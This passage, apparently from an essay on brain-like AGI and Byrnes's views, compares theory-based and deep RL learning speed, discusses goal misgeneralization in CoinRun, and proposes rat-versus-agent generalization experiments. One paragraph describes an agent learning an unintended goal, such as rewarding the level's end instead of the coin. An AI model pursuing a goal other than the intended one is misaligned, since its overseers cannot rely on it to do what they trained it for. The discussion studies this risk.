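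On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people did, while deep RL agents in the DQN family needed far more experience. Tomov and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, then scanned people's brains as they learned such games. They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents theories of how a game works, and that prefrontal and visual areas take part in revising them.

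EMPA had advantages over the deep networks it was compared with. It received a list of objects rather than raw pixels, and its designers built in the idea that objects belong to types and interact by contact. This may be a fair model of an adult, who can already recognise objects, but it is less informative about how a brain acquires these ideas. Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped develop EMPA, is among those Byrnes counts as opponents of his view that the cortex learns from scratch. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AGI could still end up with similar concepts, but it would have to learn them.

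Newer deep RL algorithms have also narrowed the gap in learning speed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero. With about two hours of play per game, its median human-normalized score across 26 Atari games exceeded the human benchmark. Deep RL is therefore not inherently slow to learn, and a simulation with DQN is weak evidence about how much experience a good planner would need.

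An agent that learns faster may still learn an unintended goal. In CoinRun, the theories "coins bring reward" and "the end of the level brings reward" both fit the training levels. An agent that builds theories could notice this and look for a situation that distinguishes them, which an ordinary PPO agent has no particular reason to do. If the training levels offer no such situation, the theory-building agent has to rely on its prior assumptions. A person would probably guess that the coin matters because people know what coins are, but an AGI without that knowledge might guess differently.

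### Matching behaviour on and off the task

The salt experiment shows why a model's agreement with animal data on one task is weak evidence that it will agree elsewhere. A simple stored-value model could have matched the rats' retreat from the salt lever almost perfectly throughout training, but it would have predicted the opposite of what they did on the first trial in the new state. More data from the original state would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, ANCCR and the prediction-error theory both account for many classic dopamine results but make different predictions about what happens when the timing of rewards changes.

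To compare how animals and agents generalise, researchers have to train both in the same way and then put them in the same new situation. The artificial fish described earlier come close to this, since they preferred familiar companions as the real fish did, though much more strongly. A similar test of social drives would have to offer a choice between possible goals. Researchers could train rats to free a trapped cage-mate by pressing a lever that always stands beside a lamp, then move the lever and the lamp to opposite ends of the cage. They could train simulated agents, with and without a world model, in the same layout and then make the same change.

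If the rats went to the lever and the PPO agents went to the lamp, PPO would be a poor basis for predictions about that drive. If both went to the lever, the researchers would still need to vary other conditions, such as whether the trapped rat is a stranger or whether a second exit lets the first rat leave. An algorithm that correctly predicted the rats' choices in many such tests, before the researchers ran them, would be a much more credible model of brain-like generalisation than one that only learned the original task as fast as the rats did. It would still be a model of rats, which have no human language or culture and cannot make plans on the scale that worries Byrnes.
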